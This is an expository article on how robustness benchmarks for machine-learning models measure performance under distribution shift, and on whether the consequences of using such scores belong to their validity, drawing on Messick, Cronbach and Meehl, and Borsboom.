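# The consequential validity of machine-learning robustness benchmarks

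## Distribution shift and the scores that measure robustness to it

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model works on data that differ from its training data. It consists of one or more sets of such data, a metric, and a rule for ranking models or training methods by their results. People use the scores to compare methods, choose between models and argue that a model will still work well in new conditions. Whether a score supports those uses is a question of validity, a concept from psychological and educational testing. Consequential validity concerns a disputed part of that question, which is how much the effects of using a test should count in judging whether the test is sound.

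### Training, testing and distribution shift

Most of these benchmarks test classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with a label y, such as "collapsed lung". The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Among all settings θ of the model's parameters, the training algorithm looks for the one with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

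(1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction for an example gets worse.

High accuracy on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new data, because a large network can fit nearly all of its training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers that were right on at least 99.9% of the training examples in every subgroup. On new photographs of faces, one of these models was right only 41.1% of the time in its worst subgroup. Developers therefore keep back a test set that the model never sees in training, and use the error on that set to estimate the error on all the cases the model might meet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out that almost every empirical claim in machine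 learning relies on this estimate, which assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test set, meaning that different inputs and labels turn up with the same probabilities.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes many practical shifts as changes in the proportions of data from different domains, such as hospitals, countries or cameras, each with its own distribution. If a model is used in a hospital that was absent from the training data, the task is domain generalisation. If all the domains were present in training but a rare one now matters more, the paper calls this subpopulation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) follows an earlier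 taxonomy that separates diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a link between some feature and the label weakens or reverses.

Such a link is a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A well-known medical example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is plainly visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs without a drain were very common among the cases the model had missed. The radiologist then marked whether a drain was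 present for every pneumothorax in the test set. The researchers measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

Four out of five collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. A model meant to catch new cases would face patients without drains, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The gap between scans with and without drains does not by itself prove that the model relied on the tube, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the scans with drains to have more accurate labels. A later experiment makes reliance on the tube more likely. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared pneumothorax detection in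 men and women on another X-ray collection, CheXpert, where drains are more common in one sex than in the other. The difference in performance was significant in the original data, but not after the researchers balanced the two groups by the presence of a drain.

### Four kinds of benchmark

The most controllable way to obtain shifted data is to damage images on purpose, because researchers then know exactly what changed. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the main test of image recognition. They applied 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression), each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions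 of each image. The designers ask that nobody train on these versions, since the benchmark is meant to test models on damage they have not seen.

Natural shifts involve unmodified photographs, and the cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to identify. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, using pictures from the same website and period and giving label checkers the same instructions. Models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Their ranking hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) sought a much larger shift in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random, so that models could no longer rely on patterns such as chairs appearing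 upright in dining rooms. ObjectNet has 50,000 images, and 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet. On those classes, performance fell by 40–45%. Both ImageNet-C and ObjectNet remain in use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests a method for predicting classifiers' mistakes on them.

A benchmark with held-out domains needs data from several sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which collects seven image datasets of this kind. One of them, PACS, contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. The experimenter trains a model on three of these styles, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this with each style held out in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that all such tasks are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some for training. Koh and colleagues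 built WILDS around shifts that practitioners face in their work. Its ten datasets cover tasks such as detecting tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, recognising animals in images from new camera traps, and completing code in unfamiliar repositories. They worked with specialists in each field and included only datasets on which the shift substantially reduced the performance of models trained in the ordinary way.

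The fourth design keeps every group in the training data but makes some of them rare. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background usually, but not always, predicts the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

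### How the scores work

The simplest score is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

On the tumour-detection task in WILDS, Koh and colleagues' ERM models averaged 93.2% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals and 70.3% on tissue from a new hospital, a drop of 22.9 points. Some researchers divide the drop by the starting accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness through this relative drop, which here would be 22.9 / 93.2, or about 25%.

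The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on which in-distribution accuracy is used as the baseline. If the new hospital's slides are harder for anyone to read, part of the drop is not caused by shift. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to hold the test data fixed and compare a model that has never seen the new domain with one whose training included some of it. For example, when the task was to find wheat heads in photographs of fields from unfamiliar countries, accuracy was 63.3% with such training and 49.6% without. This difference of 13.7 points is a cleaner estimate of the effect of shift than the 22.9 points for tumours, which compares accuracy on two different sets of slides. The tumour figure is also noisy, since OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs.

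Mean corruption error (mCE) is the score for ImageNet-C, and lower is better. Fog hides an object more thoroughly than extra brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich put the corruptions on a common scale by dividing by the errors of a reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet. For a corruption c, let E(s,c) be the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) that of AlexNet. Then

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

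and the mCE is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Suppose there were only two. In fog the model's error rates over the five severities are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, which add up to 200, while AlexNet's add up to 250; the corruption error is 80%. For brightness the sums are 120 and 240, which gives 50%. The mCE is then 65%. AlexNet itself scores 100% by construction, and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model would do, although the choice of divisor can change which model comes out ahead.

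A model's mCE may improve only because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, corrupted or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before the division. By that measure, they found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet. The later networks were more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but they lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet when images were corrupted.

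Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with the same confusion in another way. Their starting point is a pair of imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B from 90% to 76%. B is better on the shifted data by a point, yet A seems the more robust. To separate the two properties, Taori and colleagues first ask what shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's standard accuracy alone. They plot many ordinary models, which fall close to a line (a pattern now called accuracy on the line), and use the line as a baseline β. Effective robustness is the height above it:

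effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line as 1.11 × (original accuracy) − 20.2, in percentage points. For the two imaginary models, this line would predict accuracies of 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. A's effective robustness would be 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points, and B's 76 − 79.7 = −3.7. (Taori and colleagues rescale both accuracies before fitting, so their values would differ a little.) Positive effective robustness alone doesn't make a technique worth using, because a change to a model can raise it above the line while lowering both of its accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the original model's accuracy on the same set.

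The definition of "effective robustness" varies across the literature. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from Taori and colleagues' definition. By this ratio, A would score 0.94 and B 0.84. A scores higher than B under both definitions, but the two can rank models differently because the ratio does not use a baseline from other models.

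Benchmarks with subgroups usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups:

worst-group accuracy = min [accuracy(group 1), …, accuracy(group m)]

An ERM model on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average can be high despite poor accuracy in rare groups because Sagawa and colleagues weight it by each group's share of the training data, where the unusual combinations make up only about 5%. For example, a model that is right on 99% of the usual pictures and 65% of the unusual ones would average 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 65 = 97.3%, but only 82% if the usual and unusual pictures had equal weight. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, ERM reached 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group, reached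 93.2% and 86.0%.

With held-out domains, the customary figure is a plain average. For D domains,

average OOD accuracy = (1/D) × [accuracy on domain 1 + … + accuracy on domain D]

where each accuracy comes from a model trained without the domain in question. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM models scored 88.1% on art paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, for an average of 85.7%. DomainBed then averages once more, over its seven datasets, and arrives at 67.0% for ERM. That number combines 98.0% on rotated handwritten digits with 41.2% on DomainNet, a much harder collection. WILDS keeps its datasets apart and lets the metric follow the application. For product reviews, where the domains are individual users, it reports the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

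Researchers have applied the same design beyond image classification. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot-control policies, the learned programs that turn camera images and instructions into movement, under 22 static shifts and 20 that occur while the robot is working. On its leaderboard, which policy looks more robust can depend on the choice of score. Under the shifts during operation, the policy OpenVLA falls from 64.6 to 36.4 and a fine-tuned successor from 97.1 to 64.6, so the successor loses more points (32.5 against 28.2) but a smaller share of its original score (33% against 44%). *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) applies controlled shifts to long household tasks and traces which stage of the task fails. For self-driving cars, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, re-split existing traffic recordings so that, for instance, the most safety-critical 15% of scenes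 appear only in the test set. They score how well a model predicts the movements of road users separately from how well it maintains its own performance under the shift, because a weak predictor's performance may drop little only because it was already low.

### Three uses of a score

Most robustness scores are used to rank methods in research. WILDS has a public leaderboard, and DomainBed was created because earlier papers had compared methods under conditions too different for the results to mean much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods under equal conditions, and no method beat the overall average of plain ERM by more than one point. Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS, except on a dataset of online comments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. New architectures are compared in the same way. *Benefit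 of Structured Representations* (2026) supports a claim of out-of-distribution robustness partly with a 2.25-point lead over a standard network on tissue slides from WILDS. These rankings are correct as long as better methods get better scores, even if the score for every method is inaccurate.

A ranking used to choose a model for a particular job has to hold under the conditions of that job. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes benchmarks as reference points that help developers predict how a model will perform once deployed. Hendrycks and Dietterich's abstract presents ImageNet-C as a way to see which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Dünkel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that wants to know how its system deteriorates as snow gets heavier. They tested more than 40 classifiers on generated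 images with 14 gradually increasing shifts, and the ranking changed with the type and severity of the shift. Overall rank may therefore be the wrong basis for such a company's choice of model.

The most demanding use of a robustness score is to certify that a model will generalise, which means treating the score as grounds for trusting the model in conditions where nobody has tested it. This use depends on the level of the score as well as the ranking of models, and on the range of conditions that the claim covers. Benchmark designers tend to express such claims as hopes or expectations. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate general gains in robustness, since its corruptions are numerous and diverse. Koh and colleagues hope that WILDS will lead to models that people can deploy reliably. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe how the inference could go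 wrong in a hospital. A regulator or clinic approves a model because of its overall result for pneumothorax, and the model is then used on patients who do not yet have a drain.

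## Validity: whether a score supports the meaning and use given to it

A clinic that approves a model on its overall score may draw the wrong conclusion even if the score is correct. Psychologists and educational researchers have worked on this problem for about a century, because an IQ score or an examination mark matters mainly for the conclusions people draw from it. Their main handbook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies publish jointly: the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). NCME's *Testing Standards* page has the 2014 edition, and AERA and NCME have been asking their members to comment on a revision.

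The handbook defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) calls this a consensus definition and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as one idea instead of two successive steps. Saying "this benchmark is valid" is therefore incomplete without specifying the interpretation and use. A score on WILDS might be good evidence that one training method is better than another but poor evidence that a particular model is ready for a particular hospital.

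### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. For AI evaluation, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes construct validity, which concerns what a measurement captures, from inter-rater reliability, which concerns how consistently different graders score the same answer. Most image benchmarks need no graders once the labels exist, and a fixed classifier normally gets the same score on the same images each time. Scores vary because of the choice of images and chance differences between training runs.

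The part that comes from the choice of images is easy to estimate. If a model's true accuracy on some population of images is p, and the test set is a random sample of n of them, then

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For an accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, so about 95% of such test sets would give a figure within 0.9 points of the true accuracy. Four times as many images would halve the error, but a larger test set does not improve validity. A million X-rays of patients with chest drains would give a very precise estimate of how well a model finds collapsed lungs that doctors have already treated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to an end, since people want to know about the capability behind the score.

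Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify treating a model's test accuracy as an estimate of its accuracy on unseen cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. If a tumour detector scores 70% on slides from a new hospital and all three conditions hold, the hospital can expect about 70% accuracy on further slides of the same kind. Any conclusion about another hospital, or about whether the detector is "robust", needs further assumptions, and assessing validity largely means checking whether such assumptions are true.

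### From separate types to a single concept

*Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) reports that from 1920 to 1950 psychologists judged a test mainly by its correlation with an outside measure, or criterion. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". But a correlation can arise for the wrong reason. Shepard repeats an example in which workers' arm length was related to how fast they packed goods, but only because of the arbitrary distance between the examinees and the materials. Anyone who hired packers by arm length would have relied on what machine-learning researchers now call a spurious correlation.

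The first official testing standards, in 1954, named four types of validity, and a revision in 1966 reduced them to three. Content validity requires the items to be a fair sample of some defined set of tasks, such as a school syllabus. Criterion validity requires scores to correlate with an outcome that matters to the tester. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) remark in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks and still use a block test because it predicts something else. Construct validity was for qualities, such as anxiety, that no set of tasks or single outcome adequately defines.

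Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who sat on the committee that introduced the term "construct validity", explain it in their article. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Since nobody can compare test scores with the attribute directly, they propose comparing the scores with everything that theory predicts about the attribute. They call the system of predicted relations a nomological network.

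Their worked example is an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety score highest among four diagnostic groups. Suppose too that X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. Together, these results would support the anxiety interpretation much better than any one of the correlations alone.

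This procedure can start from a poor criterion and end with something better. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first had reason to trust because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings turned out to be more regular than the sensations, and a physical theory explained why, so people eventually trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch. Robustness to distribution shift is also a construct in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, because researchers have no agreed list of shifts to sample from and no single later outcome settles whether a model was robust.

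Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, which runs exams such as the GRE, argued in 1989 that the three types of validity were one. Studies of content and criteria are evidence about what a score means, so they belong within construct validity, and a tester cannot pick whichever type is most convenient. According to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Cronbach had come to agree by then, and the Educational Testing Service's test design manuals now follow the unified view.

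Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. He denies that validity is a property of the test. Scores depend on the questions, the people who answer them and the setting, so a score's meaning may hold for one population but not another. The same problem would arise with classifiers if a test set were new to one model but part of another's training data.

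Including actions in the definition of validity raises the standard of proof considerably. Shepard (1993) discusses tests that schools use to decide which children are ready for kindergarten and which should wait a year. Even if such a test predicted school performance well, that would not justify the decision. Justifying it would require evidence that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than they would have without it. Shepard reports that existing studies found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. Similarly, a robustness score that predicts a model's accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself show that the hospital will do better with the model than without it.

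### Messick's six aspects

Messick worried that treating construct validity as a single concept might lead people to overlook parts of it, so he distinguished six aspects that serve as general standards for any assessment. The content aspect concerns the choice of tasks, which should be relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts. This requires first deciding what the construct includes. For ImageNet-C, the question is whether its 15 corruptions are representative of the damage that images suffer in practice.

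The substantive aspect of validity concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. Messick wants a theory of the processes behind the answers and evidence that people use those processes, which might come from eye movements, response times or what people report when they think aloud. For a classifier, the corresponding question is whether it relies on the bird's features when it correctly labels a landbird in front of a lake.

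Under the structural aspect, how separate results combine into a score should match the structure of the construct. Messick discusses a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Its total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and he asks whether minimum requirements for each skill would place students better. A user of PACS must similarly decide whether high accuracy on photographs should make up for lower accuracy on sketches.

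The generalizability aspect concerns whether a score's meaning holds for other groups, settings, tasks and occasions. Messick notes that realistic tasks make this harder to establish, because each takes so long that there is time for only a few. WILDS reports tumour detection results for one hospital not used in training, which leaves open whether the training method that ranks first there would also rank first at other hospitals.

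Evidence for the external aspect of validity comes from how a score relates to other measures. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and be distinct from measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence). To support a claim about robustness, for example, mean corruption error should agree more closely with other robustness scores than with accuracy on clean images.

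Finally, the consequential aspect covers the values implied by an interpretation and the actual and potential effects of using the scores, especially effects related to bias and fairness. For example, if hospitals chose models by worst-group accuracy, this aspect would include which patients received better or worse care as a result. Specialists disagree about whether such effects are part of validity.

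Messick does not require every form of evidence in every case. A criterion-related study may be impossible, for instance, because the sample is too small or the criterion too unreliable. But anyone who omits a form of evidence has to argue that the remaining evidence is enough, not just point out that data are missing.

### Two threats to validity

Messick groups most threats to the meaning of a score under two headings. Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary reliably with something outside the construct. Random noise tends to cancel out over many items, but an irrelevant influence may push the same people's scores in the same direction on every item and every occasion.

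Such an influence can make a test harder or easier than it should be. Messick's example of construct-irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading. Poor readers and people with limited English get low marks even if they know the subject, so their scores are invalidly low as measures of knowledge. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores invalidly high. It occurs when the wording or format of a question gives the answer away, when some pupils already know the passage in a reading comprehension test, or when a musician has practised the piece set for sight-reading.

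Familiar material has an exact counterpart in machine learning called contamination, where test items appear in the training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists contamination among the problems that affect reliability. But by Messick's definitions it is better described as a threat to validity, because a model that has memorised the answers will get much the same inflated score every time.

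What counts as irrelevant depends on how the score is interpreted. Messick accepts that the reading demand of the knowledge test is relevant if the test's only purpose is to predict success in a job that itself requires reading. Similarly, he says that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but that it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. A test of mathematical power without any communication would therefore be too narrow. Likewise, the chest drain in an X-ray is an irrelevant clue if the score is supposed to show that a model finds untreated collapsed lungs, but it is much less of a problem if the model will only monitor patients who have drains.

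Messick holds that both threats are present to some extent in every assessment. A benchmark of image corruptions could omit the shifts that matter most to a hospital and also give a higher score to a model whose training data happened to include similar corruptions. An evaluator who finds one threat therefore still has reason to look for the other.

### From a score to a decision

Messick relates evidence, values and consequences in a two-by-two table. The columns separate the interpretation of a score from its use. The rows separate justification based on evidence about what the score means from justification based on the values and consequences attached to it. The version below keeps Messick's entries and applies them to the claim "this classifier is robust, so deploy it", where the classifier reads chest X-rays.

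| | Interpretation: "this classifier is robust" | Use: "so deploy it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential basis** | *Construct validity.* High scores reflect robustness: the classifier also keeps its accuracy under shifts outside the benchmark, and does not depend on clues such as chest drains. | *Construct validity + relevance and utility.* In addition, the shifts in the benchmark resemble those at this hospital, and choosing a classifier by this score brings benefits that justify the cost. |
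| **Consequential basis** | *Construct validity + value implications.* In addition, the evidence justifies what people take the word "robust" to imply, for example that the classifier is safe or needs little supervision. | *Construct validity + relevance and utility + value implications + social consequences.* In addition, someone has weighed the likely and actual effects on patients and staff against those of the alternatives. |

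The entries build on one another, and all four include construct validity. If the classifier's score comes largely from recognising chest drains, a good match between the benchmark's hospitals and this one cannot justify deploying it. Construct validity alone is not enough either, because even excellent evidence of robustness leaves open whether this hospital needs the classifier.

The cell for value implications is the least familiar in machine learning. Messick observes that the name of a construct, such as "intelligence" or "competence", carries value judgements. "Robust" is a term of praise, and a clinic might reasonably take it as a reason to check the classifier's output less often. "Loses four points of accuracy at new hospitals" could describe the same result without suggesting that less checking is needed. For the last cell, Messick recommends comparing a proposed use of a test with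 other ways of reaching the same goal. An employer who wants productive workers might train applicants instead of selecting them by a test. A hospital could run the classifier alongside its radiologists for some months, without acting on its output, before deciding whether to use it.

Messick admits that the boundaries between the cells are fuzzy, since consequences are a form of evidence and interpreting a score is already a way of using it. Shepard (1993) objects that researchers who start with the meaning of the score and add relevance, values and consequences afterwards typically never reach the consequences. Messick's dense, 100-page chapter of 1989, with its warning that validation never ends, gives practitioners an excuse to stop early. Shepard would begin by asking what a testing practice is claimed to achieve and use the answer to decide which evidence is urgent. For the X-ray classifier,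 comparing the hospital's own patients with those in the test set would be near the top of the list, well ahead of a general theory of robustness.

### Validity as a causal relation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) presents the best-known rival to Messick's view, and a much simpler one. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence of this or puts the readings to good use. On this view, validity is a fact about the test that either holds or does not, and Messick's judgement about evidence is at best an opinion on whether it holds.

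Because they define validity causally, Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes. Messick writes that such studies may provide the most illuminating evidence of all, but he treats them as one source among several. They are unusually feasible in machine learning. *Position* (2025), which opposes testing AI systems with tests designed for humans, adopts the causal definition and points out that researchers can intervene directly on a model, which does not remember earlier trials unless someone lets it. With Waterbirds, for example, they can show a model the same bird against land and water backgrounds and see whether its answer changes.

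That experiment shows whether the background affects the answers. Showing that robustness affects them requires knowing what kind of thing robustness is. If it is something inside the model, such as a tendency to rely on an object's shape, researchers could in principle strengthen it and see whether the score rises. But if "robustness" is only a name for high accuracy across many shifts, it cannot cause the accuracy on one of them, any more than a batting average causes a hit. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) raises this difficulty for the abilities of large language models. If an ability is defined as the behaviour that displays it, the causal account no longer identifies a cause, because different behaviours do not generally cause one another.

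Freiesleben is not satisfied with Messick's view either, because it focuses on the inferences people draw from scores and does little to define the construct. He also repeats the objection of Borsboom and others that a concept covering meaning, use and ethics is so broad that it is hard to say where validity has been established. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs. Borsboom objects that psychology has few if any networks detailed enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben thinks machine learning is better placed, since it is much easier to give dozens of tests to the same models than to the same people.

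Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two approaches as complementary, with the causal account describing what measurement is and the inferential account describing how one might justify a conclusion from it. That is reasonable for research methods, but the two approaches can still lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. For example, irrelevant features might account for half of the differences between models' scores on a test set, and robustness for the other half. The test set would meet both conditions of the causal definition as stated, because robustness exists by assumption and affects the scores. Messick would count the irrelevant half against many interpretations of those scores, and might accept the benchmark for roughly comparing training methods but reject it for approving a medical device.

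The verdicts also differ if robustness turns out not to be a single property. On the causal account, no benchmark could then validly measure it, however useful its scores were. On Messick's account, researchers could drop the general claim and defend a narrower one, such as that a tumour detector keeps most of its accuracy when a hospital changes its scanner.

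## Consequences as part of validity

Nearly everyone in the dispute over Messick's consequential aspect agrees that testers should study what happens when people use a test. They disagree about whether the findings bear on validity or on something else, such as the wisdom of a decision. Messick treats the effects of testing as one aspect of construct validity, and does not think that bad effects alone make a use of a test invalid. The common phrase "consequential validity" confuses the dispute by suggesting a separate kind of validity that a test gains when its effects are good and loses when they are harmful, an idea Messick explicitly rejects.

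### Messick's argument

Set out as premises and conclusions, Messick's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Validity is a judgement about the interpretations and the actions that people base on scores.
2. The effects of those actions are evidence of whether the test does its job, and sometimes of what its scores mean.
3. So the effects of testing belong among the evidence on validity, whether they are good or bad and whether or not anyone intended them.
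4. A bad effect may come from a flaw in the scores, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. It may also follow from scores that describe people correctly.
5. Only an effect of a flaw in the scores shows that something is wrong with their meaning.
6. So a bad effect counts against validity only if it comes from such a flaw. Otherwise it is a problem of social policy.

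Messick has no name for the rule in step 6, and "attribution condition" is a convenient label for it.

Step 2 relies on the idea that a construct gets its meaning partly from a network of predicted relations. Messick includes the intended effects of testing in that network. Suppose a college uses Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test to choose students for counselling. If the test measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should benefit from the counselling more than low scorers. If they don't, either the counselling doesn't work or the test measures something else, such as ambition, and the college has a reason to find out which. Messick also includes likely side effects, although he admits that they are hard to forecast. Testers who anticipate a side effect know where to look for it and may have time to prevent it.

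The distinction in step 4 is easiest to see when two groups suffer the same harm. Suppose some pupils fail a science test because they struggle to read the language it is written in, and others fail because they have been taught little science. Simpler wording would help the first group. The second group's marks are correct, and no change to the test can replace the science teaching they need from their school.

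Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. If validity covers actions, as step 1 says, a harmful action might seem unsupported even when the score behind it is right. Messick's own table of evidence and consequences also requires a use to have utility, meaning benefits that justify its costs. A use that does more harm than good would fail that requirement however accurate the scores. Messick does not resolve this tension directly. He writes that what matters is "not only" whether the consequences are good or bad but also how they came about, so the overall balance still matters to some extent. The most consistent reading is that harm undermines the interpretation, and everything based on it, only when flawed scores cause the harm. Harm caused by accurate scores may still be a good reason to stop using the test.

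Promised benefits require different evidence from harms. Advocates of performance assessments, which grade pupils on realistic tasks, said that these would improve teaching and learning, and Messick wants evidence that they do. If the improvement doesn't appear, the claim of a benefit lacks support, whether or not a flaw in the scores explains its absence.

The attribution condition needs one adjustment for machine learning, where the main danger is an undeservedly high score. Messick explains the condition through low scores that hide someone's competence, because the person who takes a school test usually bears its consequences. When a classifier is tested, the people at risk are instead those affected by its use, such as patients or road users. In this respect, robustness benchmarks are more like licensing examinations than school tests, because licensing examinations protect the public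 from unqualified practitioners.

### Tracing a harm to its source

The attribution condition makes a causal claim, so applying it means asking what would have happened without the flaw. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' chest X-ray model had an AUC for collapsed lungs of 0.87 overall but 0.77 on patients without a chest drain. Suppose a clinic wants to find untreated cases and approves any model with an AUC of at least 0.85. It approves this one on the overall figure, and the model then misses many patients. The clinic would have rejected the model if it had used the score for patients without drains. The harm therefore comes from irrelevant variance in the overall score and counts against the validity of using that score for approval.

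Suppose instead that the clinic's minimum was 0.75, so that it would have approved the model on either figure. The overall score is just as misleading, but its flaw did not affect the approval, and the missed patients result from the clinic's choice of a low minimum. An evaluator also has to consider how the score affected supervision, because a clinic that knew about the 0.77 might have kept a radiologist checking every scan.

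Such reasoning is harder in practice than in the example, because records seldom show what a clinic would have done with a different number. When a test has unintended effects, the 2014 *Standards*, the testing profession's handbook, calls only for an attempt to find out whether the effects come from underrepresentation or irrelevant influences. It makes whoever decided to use the test responsible for that attempt.

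### The case for keeping consequences out

In the best-known exchange on the subject, published in a single journal issue in 1997, W. James Popham and William Mehrens argued against counting consequences as part of validity, and Robert Linn and Lorrie Shepard argued in favour. Popham's title called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. Mehrens gave the example of a man with a high reading for PSA, a substance in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Mehrens thought it unwise to confuse whether the reading is an accurate sign of cancer with whether the treatment that follows does the man any good.

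The example makes a persuasive case that harm from unnecessary treatment does not show the PSA measurement was wrong, and the attribution condition supports the same conclusion. But a screening programme also depends on the claim that men are better off if doctors act on these readings, which an accurate measurement alone cannot establish. Shepard (2016) argues that because people always design a test for some purpose, validation should also be organised around particular uses. Shepard (1993) criticises a common defence of weak tests, that some information is better than none. She replies that if a test has bad effects, it may be just as important to ask whether not testing would be better.

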